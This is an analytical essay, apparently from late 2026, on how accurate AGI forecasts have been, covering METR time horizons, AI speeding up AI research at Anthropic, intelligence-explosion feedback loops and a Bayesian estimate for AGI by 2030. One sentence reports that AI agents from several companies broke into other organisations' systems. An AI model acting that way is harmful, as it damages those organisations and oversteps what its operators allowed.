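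Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether that would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old and new trends. He also thought about test scores in the wrong way. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of solving a problem.

The method of extrapolation matters on FrontierMath, where the best score was 2% when the survey opened and 40.7% a year later. Someone who expected the score to keep rising by the same number of points each month would have predicted about 70% for September 2026, while someone who expected the odds of a correct answer to keep multiplying at the same rate would have predicted about 90%, much closer to the actual 94%.

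The benchmark results call for some caution. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (RAND Corporation) that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Companies can also train their models to do well on a well-known test. These concerns now matter much less for mathematics, because AI solved open problems in 2026 that nobody had the answers to, but they still apply to the other rows.

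Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress, but the 421 respondents in the other review were close on most benchmarks and too high on one. They were probably more optimistic about AI than almost any other group, so both reviews fit the view that people who expected fast progress forecast test scores best. Yet even these respondents expected only about half the actual revenue.

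### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. Their first estimate was that real progress was about 65% as fast, so changes that took twelve months in the scenario took about eighteen months in reality.

The scenario's individual predictions varied in accuracy. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew either on schedule or a third too slowly. The graph published with the scenario contained an error, so the result depends on whether one uses that graph or the intended curve.

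The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions and got between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction separately gives 75% or 84%. They led with the grouped figure because they thought it was the better guide, although it was less flattering. In July 2026, with more data, they raised it to about 75%. By September the largest AI company was Anthropic, with revenue of about $65 billion a year by Todd's figures, compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

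The predictions graded so far are about AI that people build in the ordinary way, but the later part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. A good score for 2025 is therefore weak evidence about that part. If the whole scenario unfolded at 75% of its stated pace, the events it sets between January and December 2027, from automated coding to superintelligence, would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

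Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, describing how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams judges that it has "held up surprisingly well". This is impressive, but readers went looking for it after events had matched it. If enough people write scenarios, one will do well by chance, and people will remember that one. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's skill because it was famous before anyone knew the results. He did well there too, though he expected events sooner than they happened.

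### Where the optimists missed

Company leaders made some of the worst predictions. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, scores this as a miss. It also scores as misses Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal had come true.

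Todd judges the same people much more favorably. He finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. The two verdicts are compatible because they rest on different measures and samples. The website's scores depend on whether something happened by the deadline, and they cover the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Todd looks at how late it was, which is more useful to someone deciding how to prepare.

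Even with his rule of thumb, long forecasts would not be very precise. Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. If Hassabis's forecast is off by as much as those shorter ones were, AGI could take two to nine years.

One of Amodei's larger predictions is still unresolved. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as expecting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

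Sceptics did best on the economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Sarma and colleagues cite research on Denmark that found hardly any effect on jobs or pay up to early 2024, and a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. Both results are old for this field, but there was still no visible effect on whole economies in late 2026.

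This is compatible with the surprising revenue. A hundred billion dollars a year is about a tenth of one per cent of world output, so AI companies can double their sales several times before the growth is visible in national statistics. Economists also have two explanations for the delay, which are hard to tell apart at this stage. AI may be less useful than its test scores suggest, or businesses may need years to reorganise around it, as factories did with electricity.

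### Whether good scores carry over to AGI dates

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy in its 2022 tournament and their estimates of long-run risk. Those estimates were about catastrophes, but Epoch AI's survey is more relevant to when AGI will arrive. Half of its 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts for 2025 were about as accurate as those of the respondents who expected this later, who did slightly better by a margin that could easily be chance.

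Two forecasters can expect the same test scores next year but disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. If both expect AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a score of 40% has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't favor either view. Epoch AI also notes that one benchmark for AI research consists of seven tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas the real work involves millions of lines of code.

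Results count against particular reasons for a forecast date. Someone who put AGI in 2050 because they thought AI could not find new proofs should move the date now that it has found some. Those proofs barely weaken a 2050 forecast based on the vague goals and slow feedback of most jobs. Sarma and colleagues add that a system better than people in 80% of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

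In August 2025 Todd expected AI to get nearly all of FrontierMath right in 2030, about five years later, but it took about one year. If the LEAP experts have overestimated the wait for AGI by the same factor, their 24 years become roughly five, and the date moves from 2050 to about 2031. If AGI is more like AI's effect on employment, where forecasters have been right so far, the date stays at 2050. No forecaster's record shows which comparison is better, because no forecast of AGI has come true.

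Long-range estimates are also less stable than short-range ones. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critical forum post, describes an earlier survey by the same institute on human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and had examples of rare events to compare, it was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. People whose answers depend that much on the form of the question don't have a firm estimate.

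The weight a forecaster deserves depends on the question. People who extend measured trends, including the AI Futures Project, are the best guides to what AI systems will be able to do in the next year or two, with some allowance for delay. Superforecasters and surveys of researchers have earned less weight here than their reputations suggest. Sceptics have the better record on how quickly AI changes ordinary work. For the date of AGI, a good record is little more than a reason to read someone's argument carefully.

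### Company leaders' interests and knowledge

AI companies need to raise huge sums, and belief that AGI is near helps them do it. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes the German AI researcher Kristian Kersting as saying that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Kersting thinks that even their warnings of danger serve this purpose, because they suggest that only the company giving the warning can be trusted with the technology.

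Kersting's suspicion is reasonable. An executive who needs investors would probably say AGI was near whether or not it was, so the prediction alone is weak evidence.

But some recent statements don't fit this suspicion well. In September 2026, after AI agents from several companies had broken into other organisations' systems, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. His motives could still be mixed, since a company in the lead might gain from a slowdown that bound everyone. But in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to help develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. It is harder to see what these employees would gain from inventing a reason to slow down their own work.

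Employees also know things that outsiders don't, because they use models before release. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One who had left a leading company said that people inside remember that the objections of two and four years ago "just turned out to be false". Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems best at coding and research to themselves. If they are right, outsiders' forecasts will rest on older and older evidence.

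First-hand experience can mislead, though. In the trial with experienced programmers, participants believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that error is a good reason to trust METR's data on Anthropic more than its employees' impressions.

### Who ends up in which group

Researchers at AI companies are more likely than academics to see a clear path to automated AI research. Field and colleagues heard that this may be because company researchers have inside knowledge, or because "deep believers" leave universities to join the companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University also suggests the second explanation in Barfield's article. The same kind of selection may explain the optimism of earlier AGI researchers.

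Selection alone can produce a wide gap between the views of researchers at AI companies and those at universities. Suppose 300 of 1,000 university researchers expect AGI soon, and half of them join AI companies, along with a tenth of the other 700. The companies then employ 220 of the researchers, of whom 68% expect AGI soon. Among the 780 who stay in universities, 19% do. Nobody has learned anything or changed their mind, so neither percentage is better evidence than the original 30%.

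The same sorting affects people who work on the dangers of AI. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to make a career of preventing a disaster from it, so agreement among safety researchers that AGI is near partly reflects who chose to enter the field. Safety researchers also tend to know each other, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

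The AI Futures Project also has a policy to promote. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its proposal, published in July, to delay superintelligence until 2040. A group that wants governments to act quickly has a motive to make the danger look close. But its influence depends on a reputation for accuracy, and it publishes its forecasts in enough detail for others to catch its mistakes. It has also moved its forecasts later when its own model gave later dates.

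A person's policy views don't reliably show whether they are biased towards early or late dates. In one survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development, the opposite of what the AI Futures Project wants (Tech Brew, 2025). The researchers who ran the survey complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of opinion. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

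### The critics' stakes, and the survey on scaling

Academic critics have interests of their own. A professor told Field and colleagues that "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Another participant said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk looking like crackpots, and a third thought academics feared for their funding. Some critics have also spent years on alternatives to LLMs, or built a public reputation on LLMs' failings, and would lose by admitting that LLMs might be enough. Professors' doubt, like executives' confidence, is therefore partly to be expected whatever the evidence, though this doesn't make the critics wrong.

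Critics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. Over three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence that only a minority of researchers were confident in LLMs, at least among those who answered. Field and colleagues' interviews suggest that such confidence would have been more common inside the companies.

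But the question asked about a method, not a date, so a respondent could agree and still expect AGI by 2030. The companies have also since relied on more than size. Todd lists four sources of progress: training on text, training by trial and error on tasks, giving models more time to think, and building software that lets them act as agents. If AGI arrives through some combination of these, people will disagree about whether the AAAI respondents were wrong, because it is unclear whether the last three count as scaling up what existed in 2025.

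The respondents' doubts also predate the proofs of 2026, which most researchers had thought were decades away. A new survey could ask the same people separately whether today's methods are enough to reach AGI and when they expect AGI by any method. Anyone who still answered "no" and "after 2050" would have to explain which missing ability will take that long to find, and what result in the next two years would change their mind.

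## What measured trends in AI capability can and cannot show

Many forecasters who expect AGI soon rely on METR's graph of time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks that AI models can complete. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR measures a narrower ability than replacing those workers would require.

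### How METR measures a time horizon

The method, which METR sets out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps.

1. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks as fast as they can, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who finish it. If three people take one, two and four hours, the length is two hours.
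2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it falls to 80%.

The curve has this form:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 8 hours and k is 2/3, a plausible value for recent models. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task. It reaches 95% only on tasks of about six minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 30 seconds.

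METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trend at 50%. If so, and if the curve keeps this shape, a model with an 8-hour horizon at 50% is about ten doublings away from an 8-hour horizon at 99%.

Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so the horizon is not the time a model can keep working. It also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

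METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time, so an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do an experienced employee's day of work.

### The record from 2019 to November 2026

| Model or date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
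| Best model in March 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models, November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the long-run doubling time hardly changed, at 196.5 days (about 6.5 months). Recent growth has been faster. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

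The individual horizons are much less certain than the table suggests. By early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so there were few failures to fit a curve to. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In January Cotra had guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative, but METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess. The comparison is loose, because METR had changed the tasks by then.

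Measuring how long people take to complete tasks is another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for people who failed and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were more sensitive. A consistent timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace.

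Doublings may also not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to do it. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth between GPT-4 and early 2025 less impressive, but it does not explain the growth since March 2025, all of which lies above 30 minutes.

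### Extending the trend from 27 hours

A full-time job takes about 167 hours a month, or 2,000 hours a year. The number of doublings needed to get from 27 hours to a longer horizon is the base-2 logarithm of the longer horizon divided by 27. A work month is about 6.2 times as long as 27 hours, so reaching it takes 2.6 doublings.

| Horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
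|---|---|---|---|
| Work month, 50% success | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Work year, 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Work year, 80% success | 9.2 | 33 months | 64 months |

The last row assumes that the 80% horizon stays at an eighth of the 50% horizon, as in the example above. Counting from METR's report, the horizon would reach a work month around September 2027 at the faster rate and June 2028 at the slower one. The 50% horizon would reach a work year around October 2028 or mid-2030, respectively.

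A model with a work-month horizon would complete about half of the self-contained software tasks that take a newcomer a month. To do that, it would have to plan a project, notice its own mistakes and recover from them over a long stretch of work. This would be strong evidence that AI could take over most programming, but weak evidence that the model could run a negotiation, decide which project was worth a month of work, or get better at a job by doing it.

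A time horizon of one work-year would make it hard to argue that these systems can't sustain long projects, and it would make an automated AI researcher much more plausible. It would not establish AGI, because the tasks would come from the same few fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon for another kind of work is a thousandth of its horizon for software, it is ten doublings behind, or three years at the faster rate.

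Perhaps nobody will ever measure a work-year horizon directly. To time a single year-long task, METR would have to employ several people for a year each, and the models it wanted to test would be obsolete before those people finished. Forecasters will probably have to estimate how long the longest tasks take, which would make the measurement least reliable for the tasks that matter most to their forecasts.

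The extrapolation is still useful as a test. If the record is only 40 hours in September 2027, the horizon will have been doubling about every 17 months, and anyone relying on the 3.6-month trend should forecast later dates.

Some forecasts also depend on further acceleration. Kokotajlo's August forecast put an Automated Coder in November 2027, and he thought it would need a horizon of about a year. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will not reach a work year until almost a year after that date. For both his threshold and his date to be right, the doubling time would have to shorten, or the companies' unreleased models would have to be well ahead of the public ones.

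### How much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic

Both are possible if AI is speeding up its own development. METR looked for evidence of this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, examined internal data and took no payment from the company.

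METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks and compares the year from October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

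The AI Futures Project's 1.7-fold figure follows from METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI's contribution is about 1.7-fold. With the estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on this evidence. METR also cautions that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check the index, but on its own it is compatible with anything from hardly any acceleration to nearly a tripling. To accept the narrower estimate, and especially the 80%, they have to trust METR's judgement.

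That judgement deserves some weight, partly because METR saw data on internal models that the public had not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data on public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise at the old rate. He thinks the data on internal models rule this out.

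### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods, and AI mainly speeds up the search for better methods. If better methods used to supply half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds.

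Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so output grows with the square root of labour when computing power for experiments is fixed. Improving methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times as much, which means AI would have to let each researcher do ten days' work in a day.

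Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But people have badly misjudged their own speed with AI tools before, and Cotra's estimate depends on her assumption about experiments. Another estimate is based on the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. A speed-up of more than twofold in spring is compatible with one of about tenfold in autumn, but the gap between the estimates shows how much uncertainty the data leave.

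### Whether the feedback keeps accelerating

Short timelines depend on this feedback because a self-reinforcing trend soon outpaces a steady one. If each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, a time horizon of one work year would be about 17 months away instead of 22. The difference would become much larger over a few more doublings.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. As a simplified example of how the loop can speed up or slow down, suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes 12 months and doubles research labour, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort because the easier ideas are gone.

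- If effort rises in line with labour, the second doubling takes 12 × 1.5/2, or 9 months, and the third takes less than 7. Progress keeps accelerating until something else stops it.
- If experiments are limited, so that twice the labour gives only 1.4 times the effort, the second doubling takes almost 13 months. Progress slowly decelerates, unless the company also buys more computing power.

The same AI therefore produces an explosion in one case and a mild slowdown in the other. Davidson thinks METR's report rules out the strongest version of the second case, in which extra labour hardly helps without extra computing power, because progress has already about doubled. He still finds it plausible that computing power will limit progress later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers can't discover them until somebody builds a larger data centre.

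He concludes that the report is strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. The distinction is useful because acceleration so far has come with people directing the work and with growing supplies of computing power, and either could change.

METR foresaw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. OpenAI was more guarded about its own research in September. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to grow more slowly than those measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. Its target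 for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, later than the AI Futures Project's forecast.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program to score them, and most jobs have neither. METR concedes this, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* described a test in which maintainers of real software projects reviewed recent agents' code that had passed a benchmark's automatic checks. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it, but the agents had no chance to respond to comments, which human programmers normally get.

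A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November, provided better evidence on real work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

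The curve used earlier implies that a model with a 27-hour horizon would have about an 81% chance of completing a three-hour task. A 46% success rate on OpenAI's own work instead implies a 50% horizon slightly below three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's figure. The horizon for real research would then trail the benchmark horizon by about a year if both double every 3.6 months, and by almost two years if both double every seven months.

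Time horizons on METR's tasks and on real work may not grow equally fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's graph at 80% success. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one implied by Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If he is right, the lag between METR's tasks and real work is growing rather than staying fixed at a year.

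Part of Naam's gap could come from requests that nobody could fulfil. If 15% of real tasks are impossible as stated, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve with k = 2/3, that cuts its measured 80% horizon to an eighth, while the 50% horizon falls by less than half. Real tasks may also look short because the people estimating their length know the project well. Neither point explains slower growth, though the record covers only four months at one company. Naam adds that Anthropic has not published comparable data, so outsiders can't tell whether its models do better.

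METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as driving and operating a computer through its screen, using rougher data. It found exponential trends there too, but with time horizons of very different lengths. The similar trends make it less likely that the software trend is an accident of the tasks METR chose. Because the lengths differ so much, though, nobody can predict the date of AGI from the software trend alone.

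### Work that is hard to check

Companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This works best when a computer can check the answer, so models have improved fastest at mathematics and programming. These gains may not carry over to messier work. Epoch AI raises one form of this objection when it contrasts tidy research problems that give quick feedback with actual AI research, which is sprawling.

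Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models may have started further behind on tasks that are hard to score, but Kinniment and colleagues found progress there too. Much AI research is also easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error. A company might therefore automate most of the experiments while people kept choosing among them. That probably would not meet the AI Futures Project's definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which includes research taste, and designing a useful test is a good example of that taste.

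### Whether reinforcement learning will run out

Some of the recent growth may have been a one-off. Companies spent little on reinforcement learning at first, so they could increase it cheaply. If it takes 1% of the computing used to train a model, making it ten times larger raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. If this argument is right, the time horizon should go back to doubling about every seven months, as it did before, once reinforcement learning is a large part of the cost.

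People were making this argument early in 2026, and some expected the slowdown to start that year. METR's November figure shows no sign of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is also confident that extra training computing does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. The objection could still be right about 2027. If it is, the forecast would move from the table's 3.6-month column towards its 7-month column, which would delay the work year by almost two years but not put it decades away.

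### Failures on easy questions

An AI system that proves famous theorems can still miscount coffee mugs. Researchers at Google collected such failures in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

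The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and checked whether a model was right every time. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest models did far worse.

Most of this drop comes from occasional errors accumulating. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time. Such errors still matter in long jobs, which have many steps.

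Kelly and colleagues chose easy questions that were surprising for a leading model to get wrong, so error rates on easy questions in general are presumably lower. Of the errors, 73% involved vision, where letting a model reason for longer helped much less than it did with text. Weak vision is a modest handicap in AI research, which mostly involves text and code, but a serious one for a system that is supposed to do the full range of human intellectual work, including reading charts, floor plans and X-rays. These failures are therefore better evidence against AGI in 2027 than against automated AI research that year.

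### Slow adoption of capable systems

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is improving quickly but deny that the world will change at the same speed. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between the invention of new methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption is usually the slowest, since businesses have to reorganise their work and, where mistakes are dangerous, test each use carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades.

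One of their examples is a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and gave doctors many false alarms. They also cite a survey, now old, which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use took up at most 3.5% of all working hours.

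None of this prevents a company from automating its own research. AI companies don't have to persuade a cautious customer or wait for a regulator before using their models internally, and have adopted them very quickly. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. A Superhuman AI Researcher could therefore exist for some time while employment and output hardly changed, so flat employment and output statistics would be poor evidence that it didn't exist.

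The argument is stronger against AGI itself, because AI may have to be in use before it can gain some abilities. Developers of driverless cars drove them on real roads to learn which situations the cars handled badly, and could expand only as fast as safety allowed. If AI has to learn medicine, management or teaching in a similar way, its progress will depend partly on how quickly hospitals, firms and schools let it practise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to do so slowly. Someone who disagrees has to explain how AI could learn such work mainly from text, simulations and existing records.

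## Combining the evidence into a probability

The plausible base rates for AGI in 2027–2030 ranged from about 1% to 21%. By design, they excluded evidence about what AI systems can now do. Bayes' rule can add that evidence, but it requires a fixed milestone. This section uses Davidson's, which is that by the end of 2030, programs can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the cost of a human. The milestone counts as met even if a company keeps the programs to itself, and the probability should allow for deliberate slowdowns.

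### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Laplace's rule, counting from 1956, gave a chance of 4 in 75, or 5.3%, which is the same as odds of 4 to 71. To add evidence, multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if AGI arrives by 2030) / (chance of the evidence if it does not)

To see why this works, imagine 7,500 possible histories. AGI arrives by 2030 in 400 of them and doesn't in the other 7,100. Suppose AI's capabilities in 2026 match the real ones in 60% of the histories with AGI and 6% of those without. That leaves 240 histories with AGI and 426 without, so AGI arrives in 36% of the 666 that match. The rule gives the same answer in one step. The ratio is 60/6, or 10, and multiplying odds of 4 to 71 by 10 gives 40 to 71, which is a probability of 40/111, or 36%.

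| Prior | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (Davidson's best guess) | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| 5.3% (Laplace, from 1956) | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| 21% (Laplace, from 2012) | 44% | 73% | 89% |

### Choosing the ratio

A reader can choose a ratio by imagining that it is 2031 and AGI has not arrived. The reader then judges how strange it would seem that, in 2026, AI was completing day-long software tasks, proving famous conjectures and showing signs of speeding up AI research.

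To someone who chooses 3, a year like 2026 would look fairly ordinary. If such a year had a 60% probability given AGI by 2030, a ratio of 3 means it had a 20% probability without AGI by then. This ratio suits a reader who thinks the trends mainly measure work that a computer can check, and that a forecaster's success in predicting test scores is weak evidence about AGI. The forecasters also have doubts about what the trends show. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which time horizon would mean that AI could take over coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

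A ratio of 10 means that only 6% of histories without AGI would contain a year like 2026. To choose that ratio, a reader has to believe that gains on checkable work usually spread to other work within a few years, that METR's estimate of a doubled pace is roughly right, and that people who have successfully extended trends deserve some trust when they forecast more than a year or two ahead.

At 30 the figure falls to 2%, meaning AI would almost never get this far and then stall for four years. But it could stall for several reasons, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments or a failure to learn on the job, and a reader who finds any of them easy to imagine should choose a lower number. The rest of this worked example uses 10, which gives 36%.

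### Mistakes in combining evidence

Growth in research effort is easy to count twice. Some of Davidson's base rates already treat each 1% increase in research or computing as another trial. A forecaster who starts from one of those rates and then raises the odds because companies are spending record sums counts that spending twice. Forecasters can catch this error by listing the reasons for the prior and the reasons for the ratio, then checking for overlap.

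Less obviously, the 21% prior already includes some of the evidence of progress, since people count from 2012 because deep learning worked. That choice moves the odds from 4:71 to 4:15, which multiplies them by 4.7. A reader who thinks all the evidence of progress multiplies the odds by 10 therefore has only a factor of about 2.1 left to apply to the 21%, and ends up at 36% again. The table's 73% is right only for someone who thinks the progress *since* deep learning was shown to work multiplies the odds by another 10.

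Treating related signs as independent can cause a larger error. Suppose a reader gives a ratio of 3 each to longer time horizons, the mathematical proofs and the acceleration at Anthropic. Multiplying them gives 27, which raises 5.3% to 60%. But training on checkable tasks probably contributed to all three. Once the reader knows how fast time horizons have grown, the proofs might be 90% probable if AGI is near and 75% if it is not, a ratio of 1.2. If the acceleration has a ratio of 1.5 given the other two signs, the combined ratio is 5.4, which raises 5.3% to 23%.

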